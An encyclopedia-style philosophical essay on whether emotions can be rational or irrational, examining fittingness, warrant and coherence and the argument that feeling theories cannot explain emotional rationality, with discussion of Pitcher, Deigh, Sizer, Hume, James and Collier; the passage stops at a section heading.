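# The rationality of emotions: whether it reduces to the rationality of beliefs and desires, and whether feelings can have it

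## What it means to call an emotion rational or irrational

People assess emotions much as they assess opinions. They call a fear of garden spiders irrational, anger over an imagined insult unjustified, and pride in a distant cousin's money unreasonable. Philosophers who study the rationality of emotions ask what these assessments mean and whether any of them are true. They ask what makes an emotion rational or irrational, and whether this is anything beyond the rationality of the accompanying beliefs and desires. They also ask what an emotion must be if it can be rational at all, since it may make sense to call a judgment irrational but not a bodily sensation.

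These verdicts differ from the old complaint that emotions lead people astray. Christine Tappolet writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science that Plato and Aristotle treated emotions as an important source of irrationality. But a source of irrationality need not be irrational itself. Lack of sleep makes people reason badly, yet we don't call tiredness unjustified. According to Andrea Scarantino and Ronald de Sousa's *Emotion* (2018) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Stoics made the stronger charge that emotions are false judgments. On the Stoic view, a person who fears a tiger wrongly judges that her endangered life is important, whereas a sage would care only about virtue.

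### The parts and objects of an emotion

Take a hiker who meets a grizzly bear on the path, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She appraises the bear as dangerous. Her heart rate and blood pressure go up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her eyelids lift and her jaw drops, she tends to flee, and she can attend to nothing but the bear. Theorists mostly agree that a typical episode of fear has all these components. They disagree about which of them the fear consists in and which merely come along with it, a dispute that goes by the name of the problem of parts. (An episode happens at a particular time. Someone who "fears dogs" may be feeling nothing just now; what she has is a disposition to feel fear when a dog is near.)

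The hiker also believes that a bear is standing in front of her and wants it to stay where it is. Philosophers call beliefs and desires like these propositional attitudes because their contents (that a bear is there, that it stays put) can be true or false. Belief is the model case for rational assessment. A belief can be false, based on poor evidence, or contradicted by the person's other beliefs. Much of the vocabulary for assessing emotions comes from applying these criticisms to fear, anger and other emotions, and philosophers disagree about how far they apply.

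Fear, like belief, is about something. Its intentional object is whatever the person is afraid of, such as a bear, which may differ from what caused the fear. Hanna Pickard, in the collection *Philosophy and the Emotions* (2003), describes someone who runs into an old flame after many years and is surprised to find that she is sad. She is certain the meeting caused her sadness but does not know what she is sad about. Some intentional objects are particular entities, called targets. A person can love Mary, Bangkok or Homer Simpson. Others are states of affairs, as when a man is angry about how his life has turned out but not angry at anybody. Elation and depression sometimes seem to have no object of either sort, and then it is hard to say what would make them right or wrong.

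Bears, exams and bankruptcies can all be particular objects of fear, and the people who fear them see them as dangerous. Danger is the formal object of fear. The philosopher Anthony Kenny used this term in 1963 for the property a person implicitly ascribes to a thing by having a given emotion about it. On a common list, anger goes with slights, sadness with losses, shame with failures to live up to one's ideal of oneself, and pride with whatever enhances one's sense of who one is. The list is controversial because drawing it up means claiming that the concept of each emotion ties it to one specific property. Still, formal objects explain how people can justify their emotions. If a woman says she is angry because of her colleague's deprecatory tone, she is justifying her anger as well as describing its cause, because a deprecatory tone is a kind of slight.

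An emotion also needs a cognitive base, which is the perception, belief, memory or imagining that brings its object to mind. The hiker sees the bear, while her mother, at home, is afraid because she believes a phone message. This base is distinct from the evaluation. As Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson point out in the same collection, nobody can be angry that the university denied her tenure without believing that it did. But people get angry about many other things, and a person can believe that she failed to get tenure without being angry at all.

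### Fittingness, warrant, coherence and strategy

Szanto and Tietjen (2025) remark in *The Appropriateness of Political Emotions* that the literature uses evaluative terms such as "correct", "apt", "justified" and "warranted" inconsistently, sometimes for one idea and sometimes for several. At least four ideas need separate names.

A woman swimming in the sea notices a shark beside her and is afraid. Her fear is fitting because the shark is dangerous. An emotion is fitting when its particular object really has the property that is the emotion's formal object. If the shark were instead a realistic replica that harmless marine biologists were steering by remote control, her fear would be unfitting, because nothing in the water would be dangerous. It would still be warranted, because warrant depends on the evidence a person has. What she can see is good evidence of a shark, and she doesn't know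 about the biologists.

An emotion can also be fitting without being warranted, as when a swimmer who panics at every dark patch in the water happens to panic at a shark. An emotion isn't warranted just because anyone might have felt it. Patricia Greenspan, also writing in *Philosophy and the Emotions*, mentions the habit of blaming the messenger for bad news, which is normal and understandable but has no real grounds.

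It would be odd to call the woman who fears the replica irrational. In everyday talk, people seem to call emotions irrational more for being unwarranted than for being unfitting, even though philosophers often count both warrant and fittingness as forms of rationality. Fittingness parallels the truth of a belief, and warrant parallels its evidential support. Many philosophers take the parallel with truth literally, though Naar (2021), in *The fittingness of emotions*, rejects it.

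People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether an emotion is fitting. In a conversation with Scarantino (2016), *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms observed that a person can choke on a cherry, and that if this were enough to make eating cherries dangerous, everything would be dangerous. A harm has to be bad enough and likely enough to count as a danger, and no measurement settles how bad or how likely it must be. Two parents may agree on the odds that heading a football will concuss a child and still disagree about whether heading is dangerous. D'Arms thinks they are disagreeing about what merits fear. If he is right, calling a fear fitting is a value judgment, and nobody can avoid making it by first establishing neutrally what is dangerous.

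An emotion is coherent when it is consistent with the person's judgments and other emotions. Someone who fears flying and believes it is dangerous is coherent, although the fear is unfitting because plane accidents are so rare. Someone who fears flying while sincerely believing it is safe is incoherent, as is a man who was angry at Tom for bad-mouthing him to a colleague, learns that Tom did no such thing, and stays angry. The philosopher Bennett Helm extends this requirement to patterns of emotion. On his view, a person who cares about staying alive and fears a disease that threatens to kill her would be irrational not to feel relief when the threat passes. Coherence alone does little to recommend an emotion, since a person can be consistently wrong.

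An emotion's strategic rationality depends on what it does for the person who has it. Suppose a customer wants to return used merchandise but has lost the receipt, and he angrily berates a clerk who has done nothing to deserve it. The frightened clerk gives him the refund. His anger is unfitting and unwarranted, but it serves his interests very well. In Greenspan's subtler example, the customer has a real complaint against the store. She could let it go out of sympathy for an overburdened clerk, but instead she goes back over her dealings with the store until she is angry, so that she can argue more forcefully. The facts support her anger, and it is also useful. Greenspan calls this usefulness "adaptiveness" and distinguishes it from being supported by the facts, because the anger could get the same results if the grievance had no basis.

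An emotion can fail strategically because of the means it leads someone to use or the end it aims at. A man in a burning house panics, ignores the fireman's directions and runs through the nearest door into the one part of the house with no exit. Safety is a good end, but his panic leads him to pursue it by fatal means. When a job candidate gets angry at the interviewer, the fault is in the end, because nothing his anger aims at matters as much to him as getting the job.

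### Moral objections to an emotion

Suppose a joke is sexist and also funny. Amusement at it is fitting because the joke is funny. Being amused may still be wrong, and it may be imprudent if others at the table think less of whoever laughs. In a 2000 paper, D'Arms and Jacobson coined the term "moralistic fallacy" for inferring that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong or vicious to feel it.

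People are tempted to make the inference about more than jokes. In the interview with Scarantino, D'Arms imagines someone who has to clean a young soldier's disfiguring wound. It would be better for the soldier if she felt no disgust, but the wound is still disgusting. It may also be better to turn the other cheek than to be angry, but it does not follow that nobody has wronged you. Strategic reasons are equally irrelevant. An employee whose sincere laughter pleases the boss may realise on the way home that the joke was pretty weak.

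Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, separates two mistakes that can lie behind the inference. The first is to suppose that an emotion is inaccurate because it is morally bad to feel, which is like supposing that a belief is false because it is bad to hold. The second is to treat a moral reason against feeling an emotion as evidence about the emotion's object. A widow may have a duty not to grieve in front of her children, or not to grieve at all, if her grief would harm them, but that duty is not evidence about whether her husband's death is a loss.

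The converse inference also fails. If a madman will kill thousands of people unless I get angry with you, perhaps I ought to get angry with you, even though you have done nothing to offend me. Szanto and Tietjen, who use this example, also point out that the fallacy has a limit, because some emotions, including anger, have a moral evaluation built in. Whether a colleague did wrong is therefore directly relevant to whether anger at her is fitting, but whether it would be wrong to get angry at her is not.

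In their 2003 essay, D'Arms and Jacobson also observe that reasons that bear on an emotion's fittingness tend to change the feeling, at least in the short run, while moral and strategic reasons do not. A father who is afraid of a growling dog will probably stay afraid if he is told that dogs can smell fear, or that he ought to set his children a braver example. If he is told that the dog is only a Pug, he has a good chance of calming down. This is some evidence that the distinction is not just a philosophical invention.

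Yao accepts that both mistakes are mistakes, but denies that moral philosophers make them as often as D'Arms and Jacobson allege. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtuous person is partly someone who sees what matters, so "a virtuous person would not feel this" can be a good reason to think the emotion inaccurate. D'Arms and Jacobson had already rejected that proposal. They argued that when a battle must not be lost, the brave warrior is best off unafraid even though the situation is fearful, so virtue requires the absence of a fitting fear. Yao replies that they have distorted the Aristotelian picture. The disagreement is about what a moral assessment of an emotion can be, and it does not affect easy cases, such as the one where a duty to spare the children has no bearing on whether a death is a loss.

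### Irrational and arational

To call something irrational is to say that it falls short of a standard of reason. No such standard applies to a pain in the lower back or the taste of chocolate. A doctor or a chemist can explain what causes them, but no one can give reasons that justify them. They are arational, meaning that they are neither rational nor irrational because they are not open to rational assessment.

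Being useful does not make an emotion open to rational assessment in the sense at issue. A sore ankle is useful if it keeps its owner from running on it, but nobody concludes that the soreness is reasonable. A philosopher who wants to show that emotions are open to such assessment has to show that they can meet or fail a standard like fittingness, warrant or coherence.

Some philosophers regard some or all emotions as arational. Greenspan thinks that developed human emotions can be assessed as rational or irrational, but that any feelings accompanying the most primitive kind of fear, which makes an animal freeze before its cortex has processed the stimulus, could be assessed this way only derivatively, if at all. Stephen Wilkinson, whose discussion of grief Yao cites, regards any part of an emotion beyond beliefs and desires as intrinsically non-rational. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive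 Science lists among the current options Steven Gubka's view, in *There are no irrational emotions*, that there are no normative reasons for emotions, meaning reasons that would justify having them.

The word "arational" is also applied to actions. Rosalind Hursthouse used it in 1991 for things people do in the grip of an emotion and for no further purpose, such as jumping up and down for joy, or rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. An arational action can come from a fitting emotion, as it does here, since the widower has good reason to grieve.

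### What an emotion might be

Whether emotions can be rational or irrational, as beliefs can, or neither, like back pains, depends largely on what emotions are. Judgmentalists hold that an emotion is an evaluative judgment, so fearing a bear is judging it to be dangerous. Belief-desire theorists analyse an emotion as a combination of beliefs and desires, or explain it as the effect of one. On their view, a hiker's fear consists in, or results from, believing that the bear may attack and wanting it not to. Perceptual theorists hold that fear is a perception of danger, or something closely akin to one. Feeling theorists identify an emotion with a felt experience. William James, the best known of them, took this experience to be [the feeling of bodily changes](#) as they occur.

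According to judgmentalists and belief-desire theorists, emotions are made up of states that people already assess as rational or irrational. Some philosophers infer that an emotion's rationality is just that of the attitudes involved in it. Feeling theorists who think the feeling is not about anything in the world face the opposite problem, because if fear is a sensation like back pain, it is not obvious how anyone's fear could be unreasonable.

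## The objection that feelings cannot be rational or irrational

In the 1950s and 1960s several philosophers turned this difficulty into an argument against feeling theories, and for decades most of their colleagues thought it had succeeded. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Emotions can be reasonable or unreasonable.
2. Bodily sensations, such as toothaches, cannot be reasonable or unreasonable.
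3. If emotions were only feelings of the same sort as toothaches, they could not be reasonable or unreasonable either.
4. So emotions are not only feelings of that sort.

Deigh (1994) writes in *Cognitivism in the Theory of Emotions* that anger can be unreasonable when someone directs it at the wrong person, and that fear can be irrational when its object is harmless, but that it would be gibberish to call a toothache unreasonable.

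The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than it may look. An emotion could still be partly a feeling and partly a thought or an urge. It could also be a feeling quite unlike a toothache, if such feelings exist. So a person can accept every step of the argument without accepting that fear is a judgment.

How much the argument shows also depends on whether its first premise covers all emotions or only some. Antelope bolt in fear when a lion attacks, and babies are afraid of large dogs. Deigh holds that these fears are neither rational nor irrational, because those words describe how well or badly a creature's reason has worked, and antelope and babies have no developed reason. He complains that philosophers who notice these cases tend to exclude them by definition. Ronald de Sousa denies that such "mere responses" are emotions, and Robert Gordon classes an animal's fear as a "flight-arousal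 syndrome" that falls outside his theory. If Deigh is right, the argument does not apply to these fears, so an antelope's fear could be just a sensation while an investor's fear of a falling market is something more. Few people will want to divide fear into two kinds this way, but they need a further argument to avoid it.

### From Bedford to Deigh

Robert Solomon, in the introduction to *Thinking about Feeling*, recalls that the emotions hardly counted as a philosophical subject until Errol Bedford and George Pitcher published occasional articles on them and Anthony Kenny published a book. All three attacked the feeling theory, which Pitcher called the Traditional View in *Emotion* (1965). David Hume took the feelings to be mental, whereas James took them to be bodily. Pitcher thought his criticisms worked equally well against both versions.

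Bedford raised this objection first, in a 1957 article. Collier (2011), in *Hume's Science of Emotions*, cites it for the claims that a man's pride in his company's record may be unjustified, but that nobody can call a brute occurrence like a headache unreasonable. Bedford also thought that indignation and annoyance feel almost the same, so something other than the feeling must distinguish them. According to Leighton (1984), in *Feelings and Emotion*, Bedford insisted that feelings are irrelevant to emotion. The comparison with headaches does not support such a strong claim, since an emotion might need a feeling even if some other part of the emotion makes it reasonable.

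In his 1963 book, Kenny gave an account of why emotions differ from sensations in this way. If pride were a sensation, its connection with its usual causes would be just a fact about how human beings happen to work. Someone could then feel proud of the industry of Stone Age ants in Papua, an example Collier takes from Kenny. Kenny found this absurd. On Deigh's reconstruction of his argument, the concept of each emotion restricts what its object can be, or at least how the person must see that object. For example, a man can envy only someone whom he sees as having an advantage he lacks.

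Pitcher gave the fullest early statement of the objection, and credited Bedford with the point. He observed that people ask for someone's reasons for an emotion and get answers, such as that he is angry with her because she threw an egg at him. They then call the emotion justified or unjustified, reasonable or unreasonable, depending on how good the reasons are. Neither practice makes sense for a tickle in the throat. To extend the argument to the mental feelings that Hume had in mind, Pitcher said only that he knew of no relevant difference between mental and physical sensations. This challenges feeling theorists to find one, and much of the later debate consists of attempts to do so.

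In a 1967 encyclopedia article, William Alston wrote that some sinkings in the stomach are emotional "because they stem from an evaluation of ...", while others stem from indigestion (the passage is reproduced in Futility Closet's *Emotion and Belief*, 2014). Alston was explaining what makes a sensation emotional, but his example also suggests why only the first kind of sinking is open to criticism. We can ask whether the thing really is dangerous, but there is no similar question to ask about indigestion. Still, "stem from" is causal language, and a feeling theorist can agree that evaluations cause emotional feelings.

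Gabriele Taylor's "Justifying the Emotions" (1975) shifted the focus from criticising emotions to defending them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws on it for its example of a jealous lover who justifies his jealousy by pointing out that a rival is poaching on his emotional property.

In 1994, Deigh treated the objection as one of two criticisms that had already defeated feeling theories. He called both "well aimed and wholly successful". His only doubt was whether they supported the cognitivism that philosophers had based on them.

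### How the objection differs from the one about objects

The other criticism in Deigh's pair is that emotions are about things and sensations are not. Pitcher says that a pain cannot be a pain toward anything. One could reply that an accompanying thought or image directs the sensation at its object, but Pitcher offers a counterexample. Smith gets a letter in which his father viciously insults him, and while he is feeling angry, an image of his uncle happens to come to mind. If the image determined whom he was angry with, he would have to be angry with his uncle, which is absurd. Saying that Smith believes his sensation is directed at his father does not help either, because we would still have to explain what it is for a sensation to be directed at someone.

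Pitcher was right to separate the problem of how a feeling can be directed at someone from the problem of how it can be reasonable or unreasonable. Even if a feeling theorist could explain how Smith's angry sensation is directed at his father, she would still have to explain how it could be the wrong sensation to have toward him.

The two problems are still connected. Sizer (2006), in *What Feelings Can't Do*, calls the present objection the "rationality argument" and holds that it depends on the argument about objects, since feelings supposedly cannot be rationally evaluated because they are not about anything. Adam Bradley, in *The puzzle of mood rationality*, describes a similar principle, that a state must be about something to be rational or irrational. This is a plausible account of why toothaches are neither, since a toothache cannot represent the world correctly or incorrectly if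 it does not represent the world at all.

But a state can have an object and still be neither reasonable nor unreasonable. One of Deigh's examples is a cat staring at you. You have to be visible to be the object of its stare, but the cat cannot get your visibility wrong by staring, because if you were invisible it would not be staring at you. Fear, by contrast, can be mistaken, because people sometimes fear things that are not dangerous.

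Formal objects explain this difference. William Lyons writes in *The objects of emotions* that an emotion's formal object limits its possible particular objects. Those limits have to concern how the person sees the object, because if only dangerous things could be feared, fear could never be unfitting. In an example Deigh takes from a Sherlock Holmes story, passers-by pity a crippled beggar with a twisted lip, who is really a prosperous man in disguise. Their response is recognisable as pity because they see him as suffering a misfortune, but it is unfitting because he isn't suffering one. The same property, misfortune, identifies the emotion and sets the standard it fails to meet. Having a toothache doesn't involve ascribing a property to anything, so a toothache can't be unfitting in this way.

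Moods that seem to have no object are harder to classify. Bradley reports that on the orthodox view, moods merely influence thought causally and give no reasons. Peter Goldie, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, takes moods to have the whole world as their object. Depression could then be unfitting because the world is not as bleak as it seems to the depressed person. Philosophers who find this far-fetched can hold that moods are plain sensations, and the objection from rationality will not count against that view.

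### Correctness, reasons and the person's own judgment

The premise that emotions can be reasonable or unreasonable conflates three things a theory should explain: an emotion can be correct or incorrect, a person can have it for good or bad reasons, and it can be irrational in light of the person's own judgments. Pitcher lists five ways a fear can be unreasonable, which together illustrate all three.

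Some of his examples concern how well fear suits its object. It is unreasonable to be afraid of baby lambs, or to be so afraid of snakes that one faints at seeing them in a zoo. The snake example is about the degree of fear, which C. D. Broad had already stressed in 1954. In Broad's example, which Collier repeats, intense fear is appropriate toward a mad bull but not toward an angry cow.

Other examples concern the person's reasons. A man on a bridge is afraid of falling because he believes the bridge is unsafe, although it is obviously safe. Another is afraid of falling because a black cat has just crossed his path. The cat did cross his path, but this is no reason to fear a fall.

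Pitcher's remaining case is one of incoherence: a man admits that a particular cow is harmless and is afraid of it anyway.

A theory can account for one of these failings without accounting for the others. Sizer uses the needle on a car's fuel gauge to explain how a state can carry information. If the needle sticks at empty while the tank is full, it is incorrect but not irrational, because its position isn't based on reasons. A theory that treated emotions like gauge readings would explain how fear can be mistaken, but not the other failings. Perceptual experience is closer to emotion, but it too can be wrong without being irrational. Deigh mentions seeing water on a distant surface that one knows to be dry. The appearance is false and persists against the person's judgment, yet she is not irrational to go on seeing it. If fear is like this, it is easy to understand how it can be correct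 or incorrect, but hard to explain the case of the man with the cow.

A feeling theorist might say that a fear is unreasonable whenever an unreasonable belief causes it. This account covers the man who wrongly thinks the bridge unsafe, but not the man with the cow, whose belief is reasonable.

On Deigh's own account of such cases, the emotion need not contain any false thought. Someone looks down from a precipice, knows that she is perfectly safe, and is still afraid of falling. Deigh holds that her fear is unreasonable because it is a primitive response that should have yielded to her sound belief and did not. A feeling theorist might welcome this account, since a plain sensation can also fail to yield to a belief. But a headache often persists after a doctor has convinced the patient that nothing is wrong, and no one thinks that the headache should have stopped because of the diagnosis.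 The feeling theorist still has to explain why fear should yield to a belief in one's own safety. Deigh suggests that as children acquire language and beliefs, many of their fears come under the control of what they understand. Some fears never do, and he thinks it may be better to say that these lack rationality altogether.

### Whether a useful feeling is a rational one

Philosophers sometimes state the second premise more strongly, saying that no kind of rationality applies to sensations. This seems to overlook strategic rationality. If an emotion can be strategically rational because it serves someone's interests, it may seem that a headache can be too, when it gets someone out of a dinner they don't want to attend.

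But a headache is not reasonable just because it is useful. Suppose the guest dreads the dinner so much that he deliberately brings on the headache by staring into a bright lamp. Staring at the lamp may be clever, but that does not make the headache clever. The harm or benefit of a sensation gives a person reasons to produce, prolong or get rid of it, but only what the person does about those reasons can be rational or irrational.

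Some strategic verdicts on emotions are of this kind. The customer in Greenspan's example rehearses her grievances to make herself angrier, which can be a sensible or a silly means to her end. A feeling theorist can accept this, because the theorist thinks the customer is cultivating a sensation, as the dinner guest does.

Someone may object that anger is more closely involved in what the customer does than a headache could be. Anger includes an urge to confront the person who caused offence, and it can lead her to pursue a good end by bad means. This seems true of anger as people ordinarily think of it, but it supports the strong premise. The anger is open to strategic criticism because it has an aim, and a plain sensation such as a headache has none, though it can get in the way of a person's aims.

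The strong premise is therefore defensible, provided that strategic assessment applies only to persons and to states with aims. Anyone who thinks usefulness alone makes a state rational must accept that a useful headache is rational. Even then, a more careful version of the objection holds, because a headache's usefulness does not make it correct, give the sufferer reasons for it, or bring it into conflict with her beliefs.

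### Whether sensations can be mistaken

Michael Tye has challenged a different part of the premise. On his theory, as Sizer presents it, a sensation represents whatever normally causes it under optimal conditions, so pains represent bodily damage or disorder. A pain could then be inaccurate. For example, if an infected sinus made a healthy tooth ache, the toothache would misrepresent the tooth as damaged.

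This would give sensations a kind of correctness, but not the kind the objection is about. The patient still has no reasons for her toothache, and she is not irrational if the tooth goes on hurting after the dentist has shown her that it is sound.

The theory faces a further problem when Tye extends it to emotions. He holds that anger represents changes in the angry person's body, such as higher blood pressure, tenser muscles and faster breathing. Anger would then be accurate whenever the body was in that condition, whether or not anybody had done anything offensive. Similarly, a swimmer's fear of a replica shark would accurately represent her own pulse, but people who call her fear mistaken mean that the shark isn't dangerous.

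A better way to resist Pitcher may be to question how much emotional feelings resemble toothaches. Alston (1969), in *Feelings*, complained that philosophers kept denying that emotions were "just" feelings without saying what a feeling was. He remarked that, for all they had shown, feelings might also contain thoughts and motives. We use the word "feeling" for both sleepiness and embarrassment over having forgotten to send a letter, and a person could hardly feel that embarrassment without believing that she forgot.

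Alston then asked how people describe such feelings. Someone explaining how embarrassment differs from anger will say that embarrassment involves blushing, an urge to hide and the wish that one had never done the thing, while anger involves clenched fists and an impulse to hurt somebody. There seems to be no other way to explain the difference, because one cannot isolate a pure quality of embarrassment as one can attend to the hue of a patch of colour and ignore its shape. Alston concluded that the concept of feeling embarrassed depends on the concept of being embarrassed, thoughts and motives included. If he is right, this at least begins to answer Pitcher's challenge to name a relevant difference, since a description of a toothache need not mention anything the sufferer thinks or wants. However, Alston's evidence is about concepts, and a feeling that we can describe only by mentioning thoughts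 might still contain none.

### Sizer on what feelings cannot do

Sizer agrees with Pitcher that emotions are not feelings, but she thinks the argument from rationality is a poor way to show this. Many emotions seem to arise independently of the person's beliefs and desires, and she notes that several philosophers think these cannot be assessed as rational or irrational. She also thinks the argument from rationality rests on the argument about objects, which she sees as facing a dilemma. If being about something requires content that can be true or false, some emotions are probably not about anything. If it requires less, feelings such as pain may be about something too, as Tye holds.

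Sizer proposes to ask instead what emotions do, and whether feelings could do it. She argues that emotions are more like heart attacks than like itches, which are nothing apart from how they feel. The feeling of a heart attack doesn't damage the heart muscle, as the attack itself does, but it may get the person to call an ambulance. She cites the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, according to whom the brain starts the fear response without any conscious process and the feeling comes later, although people ordinarily suppose that fear makes them run. A walker who meets a rattlesnake may already have jumped back by the time she feels afraid. The feeling affects her behaviour later, when she remembers it before her next walk and puts on sturdier boots.

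The evidence about timing is strongest for sudden fright, and Sizer allows that a feeling of fear may sometimes get us running. A man who writes an angry letter after brooding over an insult for a week has felt angry for days before he acts. Her argument also does not solve the puzzle about rationality, because the emotions she distinguishes from feelings are coordinated changes in the body and brain, including changes in heart rate, muscles and hormones. If it is hard to explain how a sensation could be unreasonable, it is equally hard to explain how a surge of adrenaline could be.

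### What a feeling theorist has to deny

To answer the objection, a feeling theorist must reject one of its premises or show that its conclusion does not count against her theory. The most direct reply is to deny that emotions can be reasonable or unreasonable. She must then explain why people constantly speak as if they could be, and why they give reasons for their anger but not for their itches.

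She might instead deny that sensations are beyond rational assessment. Tye's theory is not enough to support this, because it implies that pains can be accurate or inaccurate, but not that anyone has reasons for them. She would need an example of a sensation that someone has for reasons, or one that is irrational given what the person believes, and toothaches and tickles are unlikely to be either.

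Other philosophers accept all three premises and say that emotions are feelings of a different sort. Sizer mentions Michael Stocker's "psychic feelings", which have objects and can be rationally evaluated, and Goldie's "feeling towards". Kriegel, in *Towards a New Feeling Theory of Emotion*, also wants to modify the old feeling theory, which he says most philosophers now dismiss as hopelessly naive. On such views the argument is sound but refutes only theories that treat emotions as feelings like toothaches.

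The remaining premise is that an emotion could not be reasonable or unreasonable if it were just like a toothache. Someone who denies this holds that a sensation which is not itself about anything can count as unreasonable because of the belief behind it. Hume allowed this as a loose way of speaking, and Collier defends him. Pitcher anticipated this reply and answered with an example. If I unreasonably come to believe that I have lost my fortune, and the belief gives me a headache, no one would be tempted to call the headache unreasonable. Anyone who denies the premise therefore has to explain why an unreasonable belief can make a fear unreasonable but not a headache.

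## Replies that keep emotions as plain feelings

Hume had an answer to Pitcher's argument more than two centuries before Pitcher published it. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), set out to refute the old picture of reason and passion fighting for control of a person. To be contrary to reason, he argued, is to be contrary to truth. Only something that represents the world can be contrary to truth, because the conflict consists in an idea's failing to match the thing it copies. But a passion copies nothing. Hume calls it an "original existence", and writes that when he is angry he no more refers to another object "than when I am thirsty, or sick, or more than five foot high". So no passion can be contrary to reason. (He uses "passion" for desires as well as for emotions like anger and grief.)

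Hume knew that people call hopes and fears unreasonable, and he accepted this in two loose senses. In one, the passion rests on a false supposition, as when a householder fears a burglar who isn't there. In the other, the passion leads someone to choose means that won't achieve his end, because he is wrong about cause and effect, as when the man who panics in the burning house runs for the wrong door. Hume says that in both cases the judgment is really what is unreasonable, not the passion.

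It is fairer to take Hume to mean any false supposition about an object, although he describes it as one about whether the object exists. A few lines later he gives the example of wanting a fruit because he thinks it delicious, and losing the desire when someone convinces him that it is not. He was wrong only about the fruit's taste. Hume's description also seems too narrow for a father who is frightened of a Pug, since he is not wrong about whether there is a dog.

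If Hume is right, the argument against feeling theories depends on an ambiguity in "unreasonable". In the strict sense, no emotion is unreasonable, so the argument's first premise is false. In the loose sense, emotions can be unreasonable, but the argument is then wrong to deny that plain feelings can be too, since they can also rest on false suppositions.

### Whether Hume's passions have objects

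Hume's remark about being five foot high has embarrassed many of his admirers, because elsewhere in the *Treatise* he says that the object of pride is oneself and the object of love is another person. Qu's *The Simple Duality* collects some of their verdicts. Terence Penelhum found the passage "wildly implausible", Annette Baier thought it "very silly", and Robert Fogelin called it a "disaster".

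Qu thinks they have misread Hume's argument. For Hume, an idea represents a thing by resembling it and deriving from it, roughly as a portrait does. A passion might be directed at someone without being a copy of anyone, and Hume needs only the claim that passions are not copies. Páll Árdal, Rachel Cohon, Don Garrett and Amy Schmitter agree with Qu up to this point, but they hold, in different versions, that pride in itself is only a feeling and gets its object from the ideas connected with it. Qu thinks the direction belongs to the passion itself, and objects that their view makes the link between pride and oneself too loose. Hume says it is "absolutely impossible" for pride not to be directed at the self, whereas a mere cause might have had a different effect.

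Hume treats passions as plain feelings only if the interpreters who disagree with Qu are right. On Qu's reading, Humean pride, unlike a toothache, has an object. But it still cannot be false, so Hume's conclusion that passions cannot be contrary to reason stands.

Adrian Piper, in *Hume's Metaethics*, rejects Hume's claim that passions cannot be contrary to reason. A knotted stomach and a racing heart are not enough to distinguish grief from fear, or even from some intense pleasures. We also have to mention the friend's death or the threat of violence. Piper infers that a passion always includes, or at least comes with, a representation of its object, and since the person may be mistaken about that object, passions can be contrary to reason. This refutes Hume if the representation is part of the passion, but if it only accompanies the passion, Hume has already conceded the point and will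 say that the mistake lies in the accompanying judgment.

### James and what is left to justify

James argued in *What is an Emotion?* (1884) that seeing a bear directly causes bodily changes, such as trembling, and that fear is our feeling of those changes. People ordinarily suppose that the fear comes first and makes us tremble. His main argument is a thought experiment in which we imagine being in a rage and then remove the flushed face, the clenched teeth, the turmoil in the chest and the impulse to act. James thought that no rage would remain, only a cold judgment that somebody deserves punishment. He limited this claim to emotions that have a distinct bodily expression.

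James said his theory would be wrong if someone with no bodily sensation still had strong emotions. A German physician, Adolf Strümpell, had treated a fifteen-year-old shoemaker's apprentice who had sensation only in one eye and one ear. The boy showed grief, shame and anger, and seemed afraid that Strümpell would punish him. James answered that these might have been only the outward signs of emotion, since nobody had asked the boy what he felt. Strümpell agreed that the case did not settle the question.

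The cold judgment that remains at the end of the thought experiment is the only part of the episode that anyone could justify. We can ask whether the offender deserves punishment, but we cannot ask what justifies a flushed face or the sensation of flushing. James makes this distinction when he writes about art and science. He says that seeing that something is right and feeling a thrill at it are "two things, not one", and that an expert critic may do the first while hardly feeling the second.

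James still criticises emotions, however. He calls stage fright "wholly irrational" because speakers feel it even when they are convinced that the audience's opinion of them has no practical importance. He does not say what "irrational" means if stage fright is a bodily sensation. Perhaps he means only that it conflicts with the speaker's considered judgment, but plenty of sensations do that. The remedies he recommends do not involve reasons. He advises counting to ten when angry, and describes a friend whose attacks of dread ended once he managed to breathe deeply and stand up straight. Telling the frightened father that the dog is only a Pug seems to be a different kind of remedy. James could reply that the news changes how the father perceives the dog, and that the perception was what made him tremble. This explains why the news calms the father, but not why it should count as a reason.

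### Assessment on loan from belief

Collier thinks Hume's loose sense is all a feeling theorist needs. On his account, an emotion has no object or correctness of its own but gets both from the beliefs that cause it. Calling a man's pride in his company's record unreasonable is saying that it rests on a false or unjustified belief. Hume mentions only false suppositions in this passage, so "unjustified" is an addition, which is useful because a false belief can be reasonable.

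Collier supposes that the man has falsified his company's accounts. His pride is then inappropriate because it comes from a belief in accomplishments that do not exist. The example is odd, though, because a man who has falsified the accounts ought to know that the profits are fictitious. Whether he has a false belief that could make his pride inappropriate depends on how we fill in the story.

Suppose a man is proud that his company had a record year, but his accountant secretly falsified the records and the auditors noticed nothing. His pride is unfitting because there was no record year, but it is warranted because he has good evidence that there was one. Collier's account implies both, because his belief is false but justified. Now suppose instead that the man changed the figures himself long ago and has since talked himself into believing them. Then his belief is false and unjustified,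 and his pride is unfitting and unwarranted.

But he may remember exactly what he did and still feel proud when he reads the figures out to the shareholders. He then has no false belief about the profits, so Collier has to find some other belief to explain why the pride is irrational. Perhaps the man thinks he deserves the applause. Or perhaps he is proud of having fooled everyone, in which case his belief may be true and his pride is shameful rather than mistaken. But if he is simply proud of a success he knows he never had, he has no faulty belief, even though this is the case in which people would be quickest to call his pride irrational.

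Pride can also look unreasonable when everything the person believes is true. Hume allows that people are proud of their native country's fine climate, and Collier agrees. Someone might still find such pride silly, since nobody can take credit for the weather. Collier could answer that the proud person falsely believes the weather is to his credit, but Hume's psychology does not require this belief. On his account, pride arises when something pleases us and we associate it with ourselves. This requires so little judgment that he thinks animals feel pride too.

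Hume has another way to criticise the feeling. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on the Emotions*, he thinks we correct our sentiments by taking a "general point of view", which adjusts for our partiality to whatever is close to us. According to the entry, this is a standard of appropriateness, not rationality. A Humean can therefore call pride in the weather inappropriate, but not irrational.

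### Why the headache does not borrow too

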